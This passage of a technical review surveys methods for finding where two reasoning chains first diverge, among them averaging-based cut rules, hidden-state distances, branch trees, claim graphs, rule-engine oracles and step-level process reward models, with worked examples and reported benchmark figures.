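The program cuts where J is highest, or at the earliest such point if there is a tie. If no cut gives a positive J, it keeps none of chain A.

For a chain of six steps with similarities 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3, the calculation is:

| Cut after step | Mean before | Mean after | Difference | Weight | J |
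|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.12 |

The cut falls between steps 3 and 4. Averaging makes the rule less sensitive than a simple threshold to a single odd step, because one reworded line in an otherwise similar passage lowers the mean only a little.

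The weight is meant to prevent cuts based on only one or two steps at either end. It is 0.5 in the middle of the chain and falls towards both ends, which makes early splits hard to detect in long chains. Suppose the similarity in a chain of 100 steps is 0.9 for the first two and 0.3 for the rest. The difference between the means is again 0.6, but the weight after step 2 is only 0.14, so J is 0.084 instead of 0.30.

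J still peaks in the right place if all the later similarities are 0.3. But suppose they average 0.4 from step 3 to step 51 and 0.2 from step 52 onwards, perhaps because one writer becomes more terse. J is still 0.084 after step 2, but it rises to 0.11 after step 51. The program would cut there and treat 49 steps of disagreement as agreement, so a judge who began reading at the cut would miss the split.

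Kim and Lee generated seven solutions to each of 500 mathematics problems with a small 2024 model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Where the answers differed, the program cut one solution at the chosen point, gave the model the part before the cut and up to three steps from a rival solution, and asked it to write a new solution. At least one of the original seven answers was correct for 445 problems, and including the new solutions raised this to 455.

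This took 576 extra solutions, and more attempts tend to produce more correct answers wherever one makes the cut. The experiment did not compare the rule with the same number of ordinary extra attempts or with cuts at random points. Kim and Lee list both comparisons as future work, and they report only one run. The ten additional problems therefore don't show that the rule finds a useful place to cut. The study also did not check the cuts against places where people thought the solutions diverged.

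### Comparing a model's internal states

Another approach uses the model's internal computations. For every token, a language model computes a list of numbers called a hidden state, which reflects the text so far. *Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) compares hidden states in correct and incorrect solutions by the same model.

One method divides each solution into overlapping spans of 100 tokens, with a new span starting every 25 tokens. Each span becomes a cloud of 100 points, one for each token's hidden state. The Wasserstein distance between two clouds is the smallest average distance that the points of one would have to move to form the other. For each span in an incorrect solution, the method finds the closest span anywhere in the correct solutions, and vice versa. It doesn't require dividing the text into logical steps, and solutions that reach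 the same idea at different points can still match.

The mathematical argument for the method assumes that the hidden states of a correct and an incorrect solution come from the same probability distribution at each position up to some point τ, and from different distributions after it. Let D be the true distance between the two distributions over a span, and η a bound on the expected distance that chance alone would produce. Chen and colleagues prove that the expected measured distance is at most η before the split and at least D − η after it. The average measured distance therefore rises after the split if D is greater than 2η.

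This condition is hard to meet in theory. The bound η is proportional to n^(−1/d), where n is the number of tokens in the span and d is the number of values in each hidden state. Even if d were only 1,000, lengthening the span from one token to 100 would lower the bound by less than half a percent. The theorem explains why the method might work, but experiments are needed to show whether it does.

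Real chains may diverge, come back together and diverge again, as the school trip solutions do in their visible claims. Chen and colleagues extend the argument to this case by dividing a solution into stretches that follow the correct distribution, alternating with stretches that have drifted from it. Distances should be large for spans inside a drifted stretch, small for spans inside the other stretches, and intermediate for spans that cross a boundary. The program doesn't need to be given the number of splits. It produces a distance for every span, and someone looking for the first split would look for the first clear rise.

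In the experiments, the average distance rose modestly, from about 0.67 in the first quarter of the solutions to 0.75 in the last. To see whether this reflected worse reasoning, Chen and colleagues stopped solutions at many points and had the model finish each one 16 times. As the solutions went on, the share of correct endings fell while the distance rose, with a correlation of −0.96 between the averages.

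That figure overstates the relationship, because both quantities change with position in the text. Among spans at similar positions, the correlation was only −0.055 early in the solutions and strengthened to −0.225 later. At points where the share of correct endings changed by at least one in 16, the correlation between that change and the change in distance was −0.42. So the distance contains some information about where reasoning goes wrong, but too little to single out one step for a judge.

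Weak information can still be useful in training, where its errors average out over thousands of solutions. The usual training method gives every token in a solution the same share of credit or blame. Chen and colleagues gave a larger share to tokens in spans with large distances. Average scores on five mathematics benchmarks rose by about 1.5 points for each of three models, and scores on five programming benchmarks rose by 0.6 to 1.1 points. The researchers chose the best version of each model by its scores on those same benchmarks, so all the scores are somewhat inflated, including those for the usual method.

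Two other measures that compare spans as whole clouds of points worked almost as well as the Wasserstein distance. Cosine similarity between the clouds' average points scored 48.4%, below the 48.8% from ordinary training. The difference is small, but it suggests that averaging a passage into a single list of numbers can remove information that matters.

The method has further limits when applied to two conflicting chains. It needs access to the model's hidden states, which are not directly comparable between different models. In training, Chen and colleagues also knew which solutions had the right answer. Without that knowledge, a large distance shows that two passages differ, but not which is wrong or whether both are valid approaches.

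### When opposite claims look alike

Similar wording is a poor guide to whether two steps agree. In the school trip example, the first real disagreement is between "120 + 10 = 130 people" and "120 + 10 = 140 people", which differ by only one character. The two versions of step 1, "There are 5 classes of 24 pupils" and "Each of the five classes has 24 pupils", mean the same thing even though most of the wording differs.

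The program in Kim and Lee's experiment represents each step by its words and by every sequence of four characters in it. The contradictory pair has 20 of its 25 features in common, which gives a similarity of about 0.80, while the harmless pair gets only about 0.47. (The program compresses the features into 512 numbers, which would shift both figures slightly.) The similarity would therefore be low where the writers agree and high where they first disagree, the opposite of what the formula for J assumes.

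Embedding models capture more of the meaning, but they often make the same mistake. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence about funding that "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96 with the original, while negating the sentence gave 0.98. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) links the problem to how researchers usually define similarity, which is mainly by topic. For example, "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" are both about the colour of a horse.

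Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a filter from a working AI system that was meant to detect when rewriting an instruction changed its meaning. The filter flagged a rewrite if its similarity to the original fell below 0.60. It accepted all 56 meaning-changing rewrites that Frias tested, including one that changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and had a similarity of 0.96. A stricter threshold would not have helped much, because the 56 rewrites scored between 0.83 and almost 1, while 15 faithful ones scored between 0.87 and 0.99.

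The filter did worst on changes of quantity and on changes from "must" to "should", both of which matter in written reasoning. A proof can fail because x is −3 instead of 3, or because the writer claims a result for all numbers when it holds only for some. Word order can matter as much as word choice. "For every number there is a larger prime" is true, but "There is a prime larger than every number" uses nearly the same words and is false.

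Frias attributes the failure to how people write. They usually reverse a claim by changing a word or two, but may replace almost every word when restating it faithfully. In his examples, natural reversals had a word overlap of about 0.72 with the original on a scale from 0 to 1, while full restatements had only 0.06. Embeddings do capture some of the difference between the two. When he compared reversals and restatements with the same amount of overlap, the two best models ranked a faithful restatement above a reversal 79% to 90% of the time, where chance would be 50%. But the right threshold for separating them depended heavily on the overlap, so no single threshold worked well. The study used only ten pairs of sentences in each condition, and these were instructions and hypotheses rather than mathematical derivations.

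The same weakness can help when matching steps. The headcounts of 130 and 140 should be matched because they answer the same question, and their high similarity helps an alignment program do this. However, the similarity of a matched pair is not evidence that the steps agree.

It makes more sense to use similarity to find each step's counterpart, then check separately whether the two claims can both be true. Language models can make that check, as can programs built to detect contradictions, but they need testing on the kind of text in question. Frias tried one that ranked pairs correctly 83% of the time on one set of examples and only 53% on another, written separately. Alignment reduces the number of checks needed. Two chains of 154 steps each have 23,716 possible pairs, while a path found by dynamic time warping contains at most 307.

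## Comparing claims with trees and graphs

Alignment matches corresponding steps, then checks whether they agree. A program can instead search directly for pairs of claims that cannot both be true, wherever they occur in the two texts. Researchers developed the methods below mainly to choose among several solutions that language models wrote to the same problem. The choice is usually made by majority vote on the final answers, which ignores the reasoning and fails whenever most of the solutions share a mistake.

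### A tree of shared beginnings

AgentAuditor, the system that Yang and colleagues built, stays closest to the order of the steps. It combines the chains into a tree, in which chains follow the same path for as long as their steps match. A program adds one chain at a time, starting from an empty root:

1. It compares the chain's next step with every step that already follows the current point in the tree, using the cosine similarity of their embeddings.
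2. If the best match reaches a threshold, the program treats the two as the same step, notes that this chain supports it, and moves on to that point.
3. If no match reaches the threshold, the program starts a new branch.

Every point with two or more branches is a possible dispute. A language model, called the auditor, works down from the root. At each branch point it receives the problem, the steps that lead to the split, and the next few steps of each branch, up to where that branch divides again. It assesses the branches for correct facts and arithmetic, valid logic, attention to the problem's conditions, reasonable assumptions and concise reasoning. Then it picks one and continues down it.

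In one of the paper's examples, the task is to work out how many pizzas to buy for six friends, who each eat six slices of cheese pizza and four of pepperoni. A cheese pizza has 12 slices and a pepperoni pizza has 8, so the answer is 36/12 + 24/8 = 6. One of the three chains added the six slices to the four, even though the two kinds of pizza are cut into different numbers of slices, and the auditor rejected it at the first split. Another chain kept the two kinds separate but counted seven people instead of six, and the auditor rejected it at the next split. Only the correct chain remained, although the majority vote had gone to a wrong answer.

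Because the tree relies on similarity, it can merge claims that conflict or separate claims that are compatible. With the school-trip chains, the program would probably merge the headcounts of 130 and 140, and the auditor would see one of the two numbers as shared by both chains. Or the tree might split at step 2, where the writers count the pupils in different ways. Branches never rejoin, so all the later steps would also be on separate branches. The auditor still sees the conflicting headcounts if the packet shows three steps of each branch, but if it shows only one, the auditor has to choose between two correct calculations.

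*Reasoning Consensus* also merges steps from different chains, but has a language model confirm each merge. Without this confirmation, the program merged steps that used similar words for different claims, such as the same calculation with different numbers. Accuracy fell from 69.9% to 67.5%, below the 68.9% for a majority vote.

### One wrong turn near the root

If the auditor picks the wrong branch at an early split, it cannot return to the right one later. Suppose it chooses correctly 90% of the time at each split, independently of the others. Yang and colleagues normally used three chains, which can separate at no more than two successive splits, so the auditor would keep the correct chain at least 81% of the time. With ten chains there could be nine successive splits, and the auditor might keep the correct chain only 39% of the time.

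Yang and colleagues therefore let the program keep several plausible branches open. If all the surviving branches reach the same answer, the program returns it. If they don't, the auditor compares them again or solves the problem itself and checks which answer matches its own. Accuracy dropped when the researchers removed this option. A human judge can do the equivalent by treating a ruling on an early split as provisional and keeping the rejected chain at hand.

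### How well the auditor chooses

The tree should help most when only a minority of the chains is right. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, AgentAuditor picked the right answer in 65.35% of such cases, compared with 34.65% for a language model that solved the problem from scratch and 6.70% for one that read all the solutions in full and chose among them. When the majority was right, AgentAuditor picked the majority's answer 97.28% of the time, compared with 89.60% for the model that read all the solutions.

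On a set of competition problems, the gap was much smaller, 81.82% against 72.73%. The paper doesn't give the number of cases, but these percentages match 9 and 8 out of 11, so the difference could be a single problem.

Localising the dispute also reduced the number of tokens needed for judging. AgentAuditor used 973 tokens per problem, compared with 1,762 for the whole-solution judge, mostly because its input was about half as long. These figures exclude the tokens used to write the solutions.

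The tree may not account for all of the accuracy, because Yang and colleagues also trained the auditor on pairs of branches, one leading to a correct answer and one to a wrong answer. They balanced the examples so that the auditor could not learn to follow the majority. In another experiment, they tested the auditor with and without this training on two sets of factual questions. In the table, "recovered" is the share of the vote's mistakes that a method corrected, counting only questions where at least one of the three chains had the right answer.

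| Method | MuSiQue: accuracy | MuSiQue: recovered | TriviaQA: accuracy | TriviaQA: recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 29.79% | 0% | 59.87% | 0% |
| Whole-solution judge | 30.45% | 51.2% | 58.53% | 53.0% |
| AgentAuditor, untrained | 32.31% | 43.2% | 60.93% | 36.6% |
| AgentAuditor, trained | 34.17% | 64.8% | 63.37% | 47.7% |

The untrained auditor recovered fewer right answers than the whole-solution judge but was more accurate overall, so it must have overturned fewer correct votes. The percentages imply that it overturned about 60 correct votes on MuSiQue and 70 on TriviaQA, compared with about 130 and 190 for the judge. On these questions, the tree made the model more cautious about overturning votes but no better at recognising a correct minority answer. Training improved the auditor's recovery on both datasets, though it remained below the judge's on TriviaQA.

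The benefit also shrinks as the models improve. With the weakest model, which had 3 billion weights, AgentAuditor raised accuracy on GSM8K by 3.3 to 4.1 percentage points compared with voting. With the strongest, Qwen2.5-7B, voting already scored between 92% and 94%, and AgentAuditor added only 0.4 to 0.7 points. Both models are small and date from 2024, so these results are weak evidence of how much the tree would help current models on problems that are hard for them.

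### Claims, supports and disputes

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Answer Voting*, compare claims without requiring the chains to share a beginning. Their system, DDRG, starts with the majority answer and three solutions by the same model. It turns each solution into a claim graph, with a node for every claim and an arrow from each claim to the claims it supports. A language model selects the passages by number and a program copies them from the solution, so each node is an exact quotation and the model cannot remove a disagreement by rewording it.

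The model next looks for nodes in different graphs that concern the same quantity, entity, relation or proposition, and picks out those that conflict. Each dispute consists of two competing claims, some nearby context, and a probe question, which is a small question that the original problem should answer. For the dispute between 130 and 140, a good probe question would be "How many people are going on the trip?"

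A second model, the verifier, examines up to three disputes per problem. It answers the probe question itself before assessing the two claims. It can then rule for either claim, declare both wrong, call them equivalent, or abstain. The last two verdicts matter because many apparent conflicts are not real. The two claims may describe different quantities or periods, and the verifier is instructed not to invent an error just to name a winner.

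The verifier doesn't see the solutions' final answers or the result of the vote, but AgentAuditor's packet includes the number of chains that support each branch and the answers they reach, with a note that the answers are only a hint. A judge who knows that two of three solutions reach £1,850 may be tempted to accept the step that leads to that answer. Hiding the answers removes that temptation, unless a quoted claim reveals them.

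When the verifier refutes a claim, DDRG keeps the majority answer unless three conditions hold. The refuted claim must lie on a path of arrows leading to the majority answer in the first solution that gave that answer. The competing claim must come from a solution with a different answer, and no other verdict may favour the majority's side. If all three conditions hold, DDRG removes the refuted claim and everything that depends on it, and the original model writes a new solution from the remaining claims and the verifier's working.

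In the school-trip example, the path rule correctly excludes chain B's false ratio of adults to pupils, because no path leads from it to the total. But a path does lead to the total from the false headcount of 140, through the number and cost of the buses, even though correcting the headcount would not change the total. A path shows that a claim could affect the answer, but someone has to redo the later steps to find out whether it does.

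### The bees

One GSM8K problem describes a beehive. In the first six hours, 30 bees leave. In the next six hours, half as many return, and then twice as many leave as in the first six hours. Finally, all the bees still outside come back. How many return in this last period?

The model's three solutions gave 90, 15 and 75. No answer had a majority, so the vote defaulted to the first, 90. In the first solution, 30 + 60 = 90 bees return. In the third, 30 − 15 = 15 of the first bees are still outside, and 15 + 60 = 75 return.

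DDRG identified these two claims as a dispute about how many bees were still outside. The verifier counted 90 departures, subtracted the 15 bees that had already come back, and got 75, so it accepted the third solution's claim. The refuted claim directly supported the answer 90, so the model wrote a new solution with the correct answer, 75.

The first solution correctly added 30 and 60 to get 90, but this total included bees that had left and already returned. Checking the arithmetic alone would not have revealed the mistake. Putting the two claims side by side with the probe question made the missing subtraction easy to see.

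The same procedure can make a correct answer wrong. In one logic problem, all products of a certain bakery are cupcakes, cupcakes are bakeries (the problem uses the word oddly), and no bakery is spicy. If dried Thai chilies are spicy or a bakery, then they are a hotpot or spicy, and all hotpots are spicy. The question was whether the chilies could be one of the bakery's products. If they were, they would be a bakery, and therefore not spicy. But being a bakery would also make them a hotpot or spicy, and either way they would be spicy. Because of this contradiction, the correct answer is "false", and two of the three solutions reached it.

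The third solution included the claim that the premises gave no direct information linking the chilies to the bakery's products. The verifier selected this claim, and DDRG changed the answer to "uncertain". The claim is true, but the premises link the two indirectly, and finding that link requires combining nearly all of them. A local comparison works poorly when one of the competing claims is that nothing follows, because refuting it may take a whole proof. The verifier's score for this decision was 0.65, not much lower than the 0.71 in the bees problem, so a stricter threshold would not reliably separate good decisions from bad ones.

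### Does the graph cause the gain?

Liu and colleagues tested DDRG on 4,868 questions from five sets covering mathematics, logic and medicine. They compared it with a majority vote on the same three solutions, so any difference must come from what DDRG does with them. Average accuracy rose from 72.09% to 72.74% for solutions by Qwen2.5-7B, and from 66.17% to 66.58% for solutions by Llama 3.1-8B. DDRG corrected 63 wrong answers and made 29 right ones wrong for Qwen, and corrected 38 and made 7 wrong for Llama.

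These gains are small partly because DDRG rarely intervenes. With Qwen's solutions, the verifier examined 3,869 disputes and ruled for one side in 1,241, but only 173 questions met the conditions for a new solution. DDRG corrected the answers to 60 of the 442 questions that the vote got wrong even though at least one of the three solutions had the right answer.

To see which parts mattered, Liu and colleagues tried variants on a fixed set of 160 questions:

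| Variant | Correct answers out of 160 |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 116 |
| Full DDRG | 118 |
| DDRG without claim graphs | 117 |
| DDRG without the path rule | 119 |

The variants' scores differ by only one or two questions, and the best result came from dropping the path rule. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the ablation therefore does not show that the graph causes the gain. The gain could also come from the verifier, which has 30 billion weights, about four times as many as the models whose solutions it checks, and may simply be better at answering the questions. To test this, the larger model would have to choose among the three full solutions, but Liu and colleagues do not report such a test.

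Another of their comparisons shows that a ruling on one step does not reliably settle which final answer is right. They replayed the same rulings for Qwen, but switched to the answer of the solution that had won the dispute instead of having the model write a new solution. This corrected 85 wrong answers but spoiled 54 right ones. Using the ruling to write a new solution spoiled fewer right answers (29), though it also corrected fewer wrong ones (63). So in many cases the verifier favored the rival solution at the disputed step, rightly or wrongly, and that solution still ended in a wrong answer.

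### A fixed vocabulary and a rule engine

DDRG uses a language model both to find the conflicts and to settle them. *CoEvo* (Zhang, Wang and Liu, 2026) restricts what a chain can claim so that ordinary software can do both. It trains a model to trace problems back to their causes, such as a fault in an air-conditioning system. The model writes several competing chains for each case. Every step must state one link from cause to effect, along with its premises, in a fixed vocabulary of things, states and rules called a schema.

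This lets a program detect conflicts by lookup. Two claims conflict in exactly two cases: they assign mutually exclusive states to the same thing, such as a valve being both open and closed, or they attribute the same observation to competing causes. The program needs no alignment or similarity threshold, and differences in wording don't matter because the chains share one vocabulary.

The second situation is a conflict only because each training case has a single underlying cause. A real machine can have two faults at once, and then two explanations of the same symptom may both be right. Anyone applying this rule outside such prepared cases would first have to establish that there is only one cause.

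An oracle settles the disputes. This program can check individual claims against rules written by experts, but it cannot solve the problem itself. It first checks whether each step is consistent with the rules, given its premises. It then passes the step, reports a violation, or abstains if the rules don't cover the claim. Two conflicting steps can both pass. For example, a cold coil and a faulty sensor might both explain a low temperature reading. When both steps pass, the model has to name a rule and a fact about the case that would distinguish the two explanations, and the oracle looks up the fact in the full record. The oracle rejects requests for information the model could not have had. If no permitted question distinguishes the two sides, the dispute stays open.

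CoEvo also provides the clearest evidence that disagreement points to errors. The oracle found errors in 42.5% to 46.1% of the disputed steps, depending on the field, compared with 7.2% to 10.6% of similar steps on which the chains agreed. A judge is therefore about four to six times as likely to find an error by checking a disputed step as by checking an agreed one.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether it pays to concentrate the checks on disputes. They measured how often the trained model reached the right cause by valid steps in industrial cases:

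| Checking during training | Right cause by valid steps |
|---|---|
| Oracle looks up facts for disputed steps | 92.67% |
| Oracle looks up facts for every step, at 3.4 times the cost | 92.44% |
| Same number of look-ups, spent on random steps | about 85% |
| The model's own chains vote instead of the oracle | 78.79% |

Checking only the disputed steps worked as well as checking every step, and much better than checking the same number of steps at random. This supports sending a judge straight to the dispute, although the figures measure how well the model learned, not how many disputes the oracle settled correctly. The voting result also suggests that disagreement is more useful for finding a doubtful step than agreement is for deciding who is right.

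All this works only in fields where experts can write down what they know as rules. Zhang and colleagues built rule engines for industrial faults (90 rules, 40 hours of expert work), medical diagnosis (186 rules, 62 hours) and legal analysis (58 rules, 28 hours). They suggest that a physics simulator or a program that runs code could also serve as an oracle. A new mathematical argument or a business plan usually has no ready-made vocabulary, so someone would have to translate it into one, which could introduce errors.

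The oracle can also be wrong about the world. Its rules come from the same knowledge that underlies the test cases, so a step that passes fits that knowledge, but a doctor or a court might still reject it. Experts who checked 660 of the automatic verdicts agreed with about nine in ten.

### Merging the graphs instead

*Reasoning Consensus* merges matching claims from different solutions into one large graph and gives more weight to claims that many solutions make. Its purpose is nearly the opposite of DDRG's, because it settles conflicts by counting support, while DDRG treats them as something to investigate.

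The weight of a claim with no premises is α, the share of solutions that state it. A claim c that rests on other claims has the weight

W(c) = α(c) × the average weight of its premises.

If solutions justify the claim in different ways, the program uses the set of premises with the highest average weight. Suppose 8 of 12 solutions state a claim, and its best set contains two premises with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The claim's weight is then 8/12 × 0.5, or about 0.33. The program returns the answer with the highest weight, so an answer does better if the solutions that reach it also give the same reasons.

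With twelve solutions from four models, the graph method was right 69.4% of the time, compared with 69.0% for a majority vote, and used 4.1 times as many tokens. The difference appeared mainly in tied votes, about 5% of the total, where the graph method was right 49.4% of the time and a random choice 40.9%. The method is at a disadvantage when the right answer can be reached in several ways, because solutions that take different routes share few claims and so receive little weight. It also gives more weight to a mistake that many solutions share.

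The graph can show a reader where the solutions diverge, even when the program picks the wrong answer. One question was whether Alice counts as Bob's relative under a tax law that covers a son or daughter of the taxpayer's brother or sister. Eight solutions ended in "no" and four in "yes". The vote and the weighted graph both gave "no", which was wrong. The two groups matched on the law and the family relationships, and differed at a single step. The eight used the fact that Bob was Alice's uncle, which treats Alice as the taxpayer. The four used the fact that Alice was the daughter of Bob's brother, which is the relationship the law covers. A judge who looked at that step could settle the question without reading all twelve solutions.

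The researchers tested this use of the graph with 18 graduate students. For each of six problems, the students chose from four options the main point behind the majority answer and the place where the solutions diverged. They saw either graphs of the strongest reasoning for each of the two answers, twelve full solutions with a count of the votes, or the transcript of a debate between models. Accuracy was 82% with both the graphs and the full solutions, and 79% with the transcripts. The median time per problem was 3.4 minutes with the graphs, 5.1 with the full solutions and 4.4 with the transcripts. The students found the graphs less effort than the full solutions, and 14 of the 18 preferred them. The graphs made the divergence easier to find but did not improve accuracy. With so few participants, even the time saved compared with the full solutions could be due to chance (p = 0.06).

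## Step-level verifiers that look for the first error

A graph of two conflicting solutions can show a judge where they diverge, but not which one is right. A process reward model can provide some evidence about that. It is a language model that reads a single chain and scores the reasoning after every step. Developers mostly use the scores to choose the best of several solutions, or as a reward when training the model that writes them. A judge can also use the scores to find where a chain first goes wrong.

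### From scores to a step

Each score applies to a prefix. As in the labels for chain B, a faulty prefix stays faulty no matter how many steps are added, so a perfect verifier would give high scores before the first error and low scores from that step on.

To get the scores, Jia and colleagues use the blank line after each step as a marker. The model reads the text once from left to right, and a small classifier uses the model's hidden state at each marker to estimate the probability that the text up to that point contains an error. The score is 1 minus this probability. The score after step 4 cannot depend on anything in step 5, because the model has not read that far.

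The usual rule reports the first step whose score falls below a threshold, such as 0.5, and passes the chain as sound if there is no such step. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, instead give every possible position a probability. If r(t) is the score after step t, the probability that the first error is at step j is

P(j) = r(1) × r(2) × … × r(j−1) × (1 − r(j)).

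Suppose the scores for four steps are 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.05. The threshold rule reports step 4. The formula gives step 4 a 49% probability of being the first error and step 3 a 34% probability, so a judge with time for a second check would check step 3.

### Where the labels come from

A verifier needs examples of right and wrong steps. The best-known early collection is PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues released in 2023. It contains human labels for the steps of solutions to mathematics problems. The annotators stopped at the first error, so later steps have no labels, as Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*.

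Human marking is slow, so researchers looked for ways to label steps automatically. One method cuts a solution after some step and has a model finish it several times. If at least one of the new endings reaches the known correct answer, the steps before the cut, called the prefix, count as correct. Math-Shepherd, an early system, did this for every step. OmegaPRM (2024) used binary search to test fewer prefixes. It first tests the prefix that ends halfway through a wrong solution. If any ending from there succeeds, it searches the second half, and otherwise the first. It keeps halving until it finds the first prefix from which no ending succeeds. For a solution of 64 steps, this takes 6 tests instead of 64.

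The search assumes that a wrong prefix never leads to the right answer and that a correct one sometimes does, but both assumptions can fail. If a model repairs a mistake in 10% of its endings, there is a 57% chance that at least one of eight endings succeeds and the search labels the wrong prefix "correct". On a hard problem, a model might finish a correct prefix successfully only 5% of the time. All eight endings would then fail 66% of the time, and the search would label the prefix "wrong". Either wrong label sends the search into the wrong half of the remaining steps.

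These labels are often wrong. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared them with the human marks in PRM800K, using seven models to write the endings. The labels agreed with the human marks for only 61% to 67% of steps. The researchers then had a language model read each successful ending, and stopped counting it in a step's favour if it had explicitly corrected that step to succeed. Agreement rose to only 67% to 71%.

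Jia and colleagues train a verifier without step labels, using only whether the final answer is right. They first tried judging a solution by its worst prefix, on the idea that a solution is only as sound as its weakest step. This failed because the last prefix contains all the others, so the model learned to judge only that one and gave the earlier prefixes meaningless scores. They replaced the worst prefix with a weighted average of the error probabilities p(t), in which the weight of prefix t is proportional to e^(p(t)/α). Prefixes with higher error probabilities count for more, but every prefix has some weight, so the model has to learn to judge all of them. The number α controls how evenly the weights are spread. Wrong steps in solutions with right answers still mislead this method.

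Gadetsky and colleagues also use no correct answers. To test whether the first error might be at step 4, they insert a plus sign after each of steps 1 to 3 and a minus sign after step 4, then check how probable an ordinary language model finds those signs. They repeat this for every position to give each one a score. They score many solutions together in one long text, so that the earlier ones serve as examples for the later ones, and then train a verifier, uPRM, to choose positions with high joint scores. The joint score could be misleadingly high when every solution had its supposed error at the same position, so they corrected for this.

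Training uPRM saves expert time but takes longer to run, at about 5.5 hours on eight processors compared with 4.25 hours for a version that learned from human marks. However, uPRM learns from the judgements of the model it starts from, so it will probably also miss errors that this model consistently classifies as sound reasoning.

### Scores on ProcessBench

Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench to test whether a verifier can find the first error. It contains solutions by open models to problems from four sets: GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic), MATH (competition problems), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (both olympiad-level). Human experts marked the first wrong step in each solution or marked the whole solution as sound. A verifier has to name exactly the same step.

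Let a be the share of faulty solutions in which the verifier names the right step, and c the share of sound solutions that it passes. The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2ac / (a + c).

A verifier that passed every solution would have c = 100% and a = 0%. The ordinary average would be 50%, but F1 would be 0 because it is the harmonic mean, which is low when a verifier does badly on either kind of solution, even if it does well on the other.

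Two verifiers with similar F1 scores can make very different mistakes. Xie and colleagues list F1 scores on Omni-MATH of 53.5 for GPT-4o and 52.2 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. GPT-4o found the first error in 45.2% of the faulty solutions but passed only 65.6% of the sound ones. The Qwen model found the first error in 36.6% of the faulty solutions and passed 90.9% of the sound ones. A judge who investigates every alarm would waste much more time on false alarms with GPT-4o.

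Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a 2025 model, has the highest score of any trained verifier in these comparisons, averaging 78.3 over the four sets of problems. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) reports this score and also presents a verifier that learned from final answers alone.

| Verifier | What it learned from | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | step labels | 78.3 |
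| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | sampled endings, with filtered labels | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | no special training | 61.9 |
| Xie and colleagues, 7B | sampled endings, with corrected labels | 57.4 |
| uPRM, 14B | no labels | 48.4 |
| Nikulkov, 8B | final answers | 44.9 |
| Jia and colleagues, 7B | final answers | 40.2 |
| OmegaPRM's method, 7B, retrained by Jia and colleagues | sampled endings | 30.8 |

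The 2026 verifiers in the table need labels that take less work to produce than those for the two from 2025, but they are worse at finding errors. Better labels help. When Xie and colleagues trained a verifier on uncorrected labels for the same solutions, it scored only 30.4.

GPT-4o's score is a poor guide to how current models perform. In 2024, Zheng and colleagues had already reported a score of 87.9 for o1-mini, an early reasoning model. That is well above the score of every trained verifier in the table, so a judge with access to a strong reasoning model should probably try prompting it before using a trained verifier.

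Gadetsky and colleagues acknowledge that uPRM may be worse than supervised verifiers at locating errors, but argue that this matters little in practice. When they used it to choose among eight solutions, it chose a correct one 60.1% of the time, about the same as nine supervised verifiers (60.0% to 60.8%). That is a fair argument for choosing solutions, since a verifier can prefer the better of two without knowing where the other fails, but a judge with time for only one check needs to know where the error is.

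### Newer tests

Some newer tests extend first-error detection beyond mathematics. *LSR-Ben* (2026) covers science and several kinds of logical reasoning, and *AgentProcessBench* (2026) covers the logs of agents that use tools. Replaying an agent's run can also show whether an error decided the outcome. Skill in one field doesn't necessarily carry over to another. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) trained a verifier on 20,000 artificial logic problems, and the verifier's average F1 on ProcessBench rose from 4.1 to only 19.2.

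The same study tested Gemini 3.1, a 2026 model, on 100 artificial chains of 7 to 10 steps. The model classified 94.1% of the individual steps correctly but found the first error in only 82.5% of the chains. Finding the first error is harder because a single false alarm on an earlier step makes the answer wrong.

Seven to ten steps is also short. The expert-graded olympiad solutions in Pandit and colleagues' study averaged about nine steps, while the reasoning traces that Wang and colleagues divided into steps for *Reasoning Jury* averaged about 154. A verifier that scores well on short solutions may not work on traces that long.

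### Chains that correct themselves

A reasoning model may write that 120 + 10 = 140, notice the mistake two lines later and continue with 130. Under the first-error rule, a verifier would report the line with 140. That line does contain the first error, but reporting it is useless to a judge because the conclusion no longer depends on it.

Models correct errors in their own reasoning often enough to matter. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) planted errors in models' reasoning and let the models continue. All the models, from 7 billion to 671 billion weights, corrected some of the errors, including models whose developers had not advertised training them to self-correct. All but one also lost accuracy, so many planted errors survived.

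Gan and colleagues handle corrections by allowing the state of a chain to recover. For each step, their verifier estimates a break probability α, that the step introduces an error into valid reasoning, and a repair probability β, that it removes an error already there. If g(t) is the probability that the reasoning is valid after step t, then

g(t) = g(t−1) × (1 − α) + (1 − g(t−1)) × β.

Suppose g is 0.95 before the line with 140, and this line has α = 0.9 and β = 0. Then g falls to about 0.10. If the correcting line has α = 0.05 and β = 0.8, g rises again to about 0.81. A judge could find where an uncorrected error starts by looking for the last fall in g that later lines did not reverse.

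Such a verifier would suit long reasoning traces better than one whose labels can only fall. But Gan and colleagues' main results are for choosing solutions and training models, where they improved on Qwen2.5-Math-PRM by 5.6% in guided search and 2.1% in training. Those results don't show how well the verifier distinguishes an error that is corrected later in the chain from one that is left uncorrected and not mentioned again.

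### Wrong steps that look right

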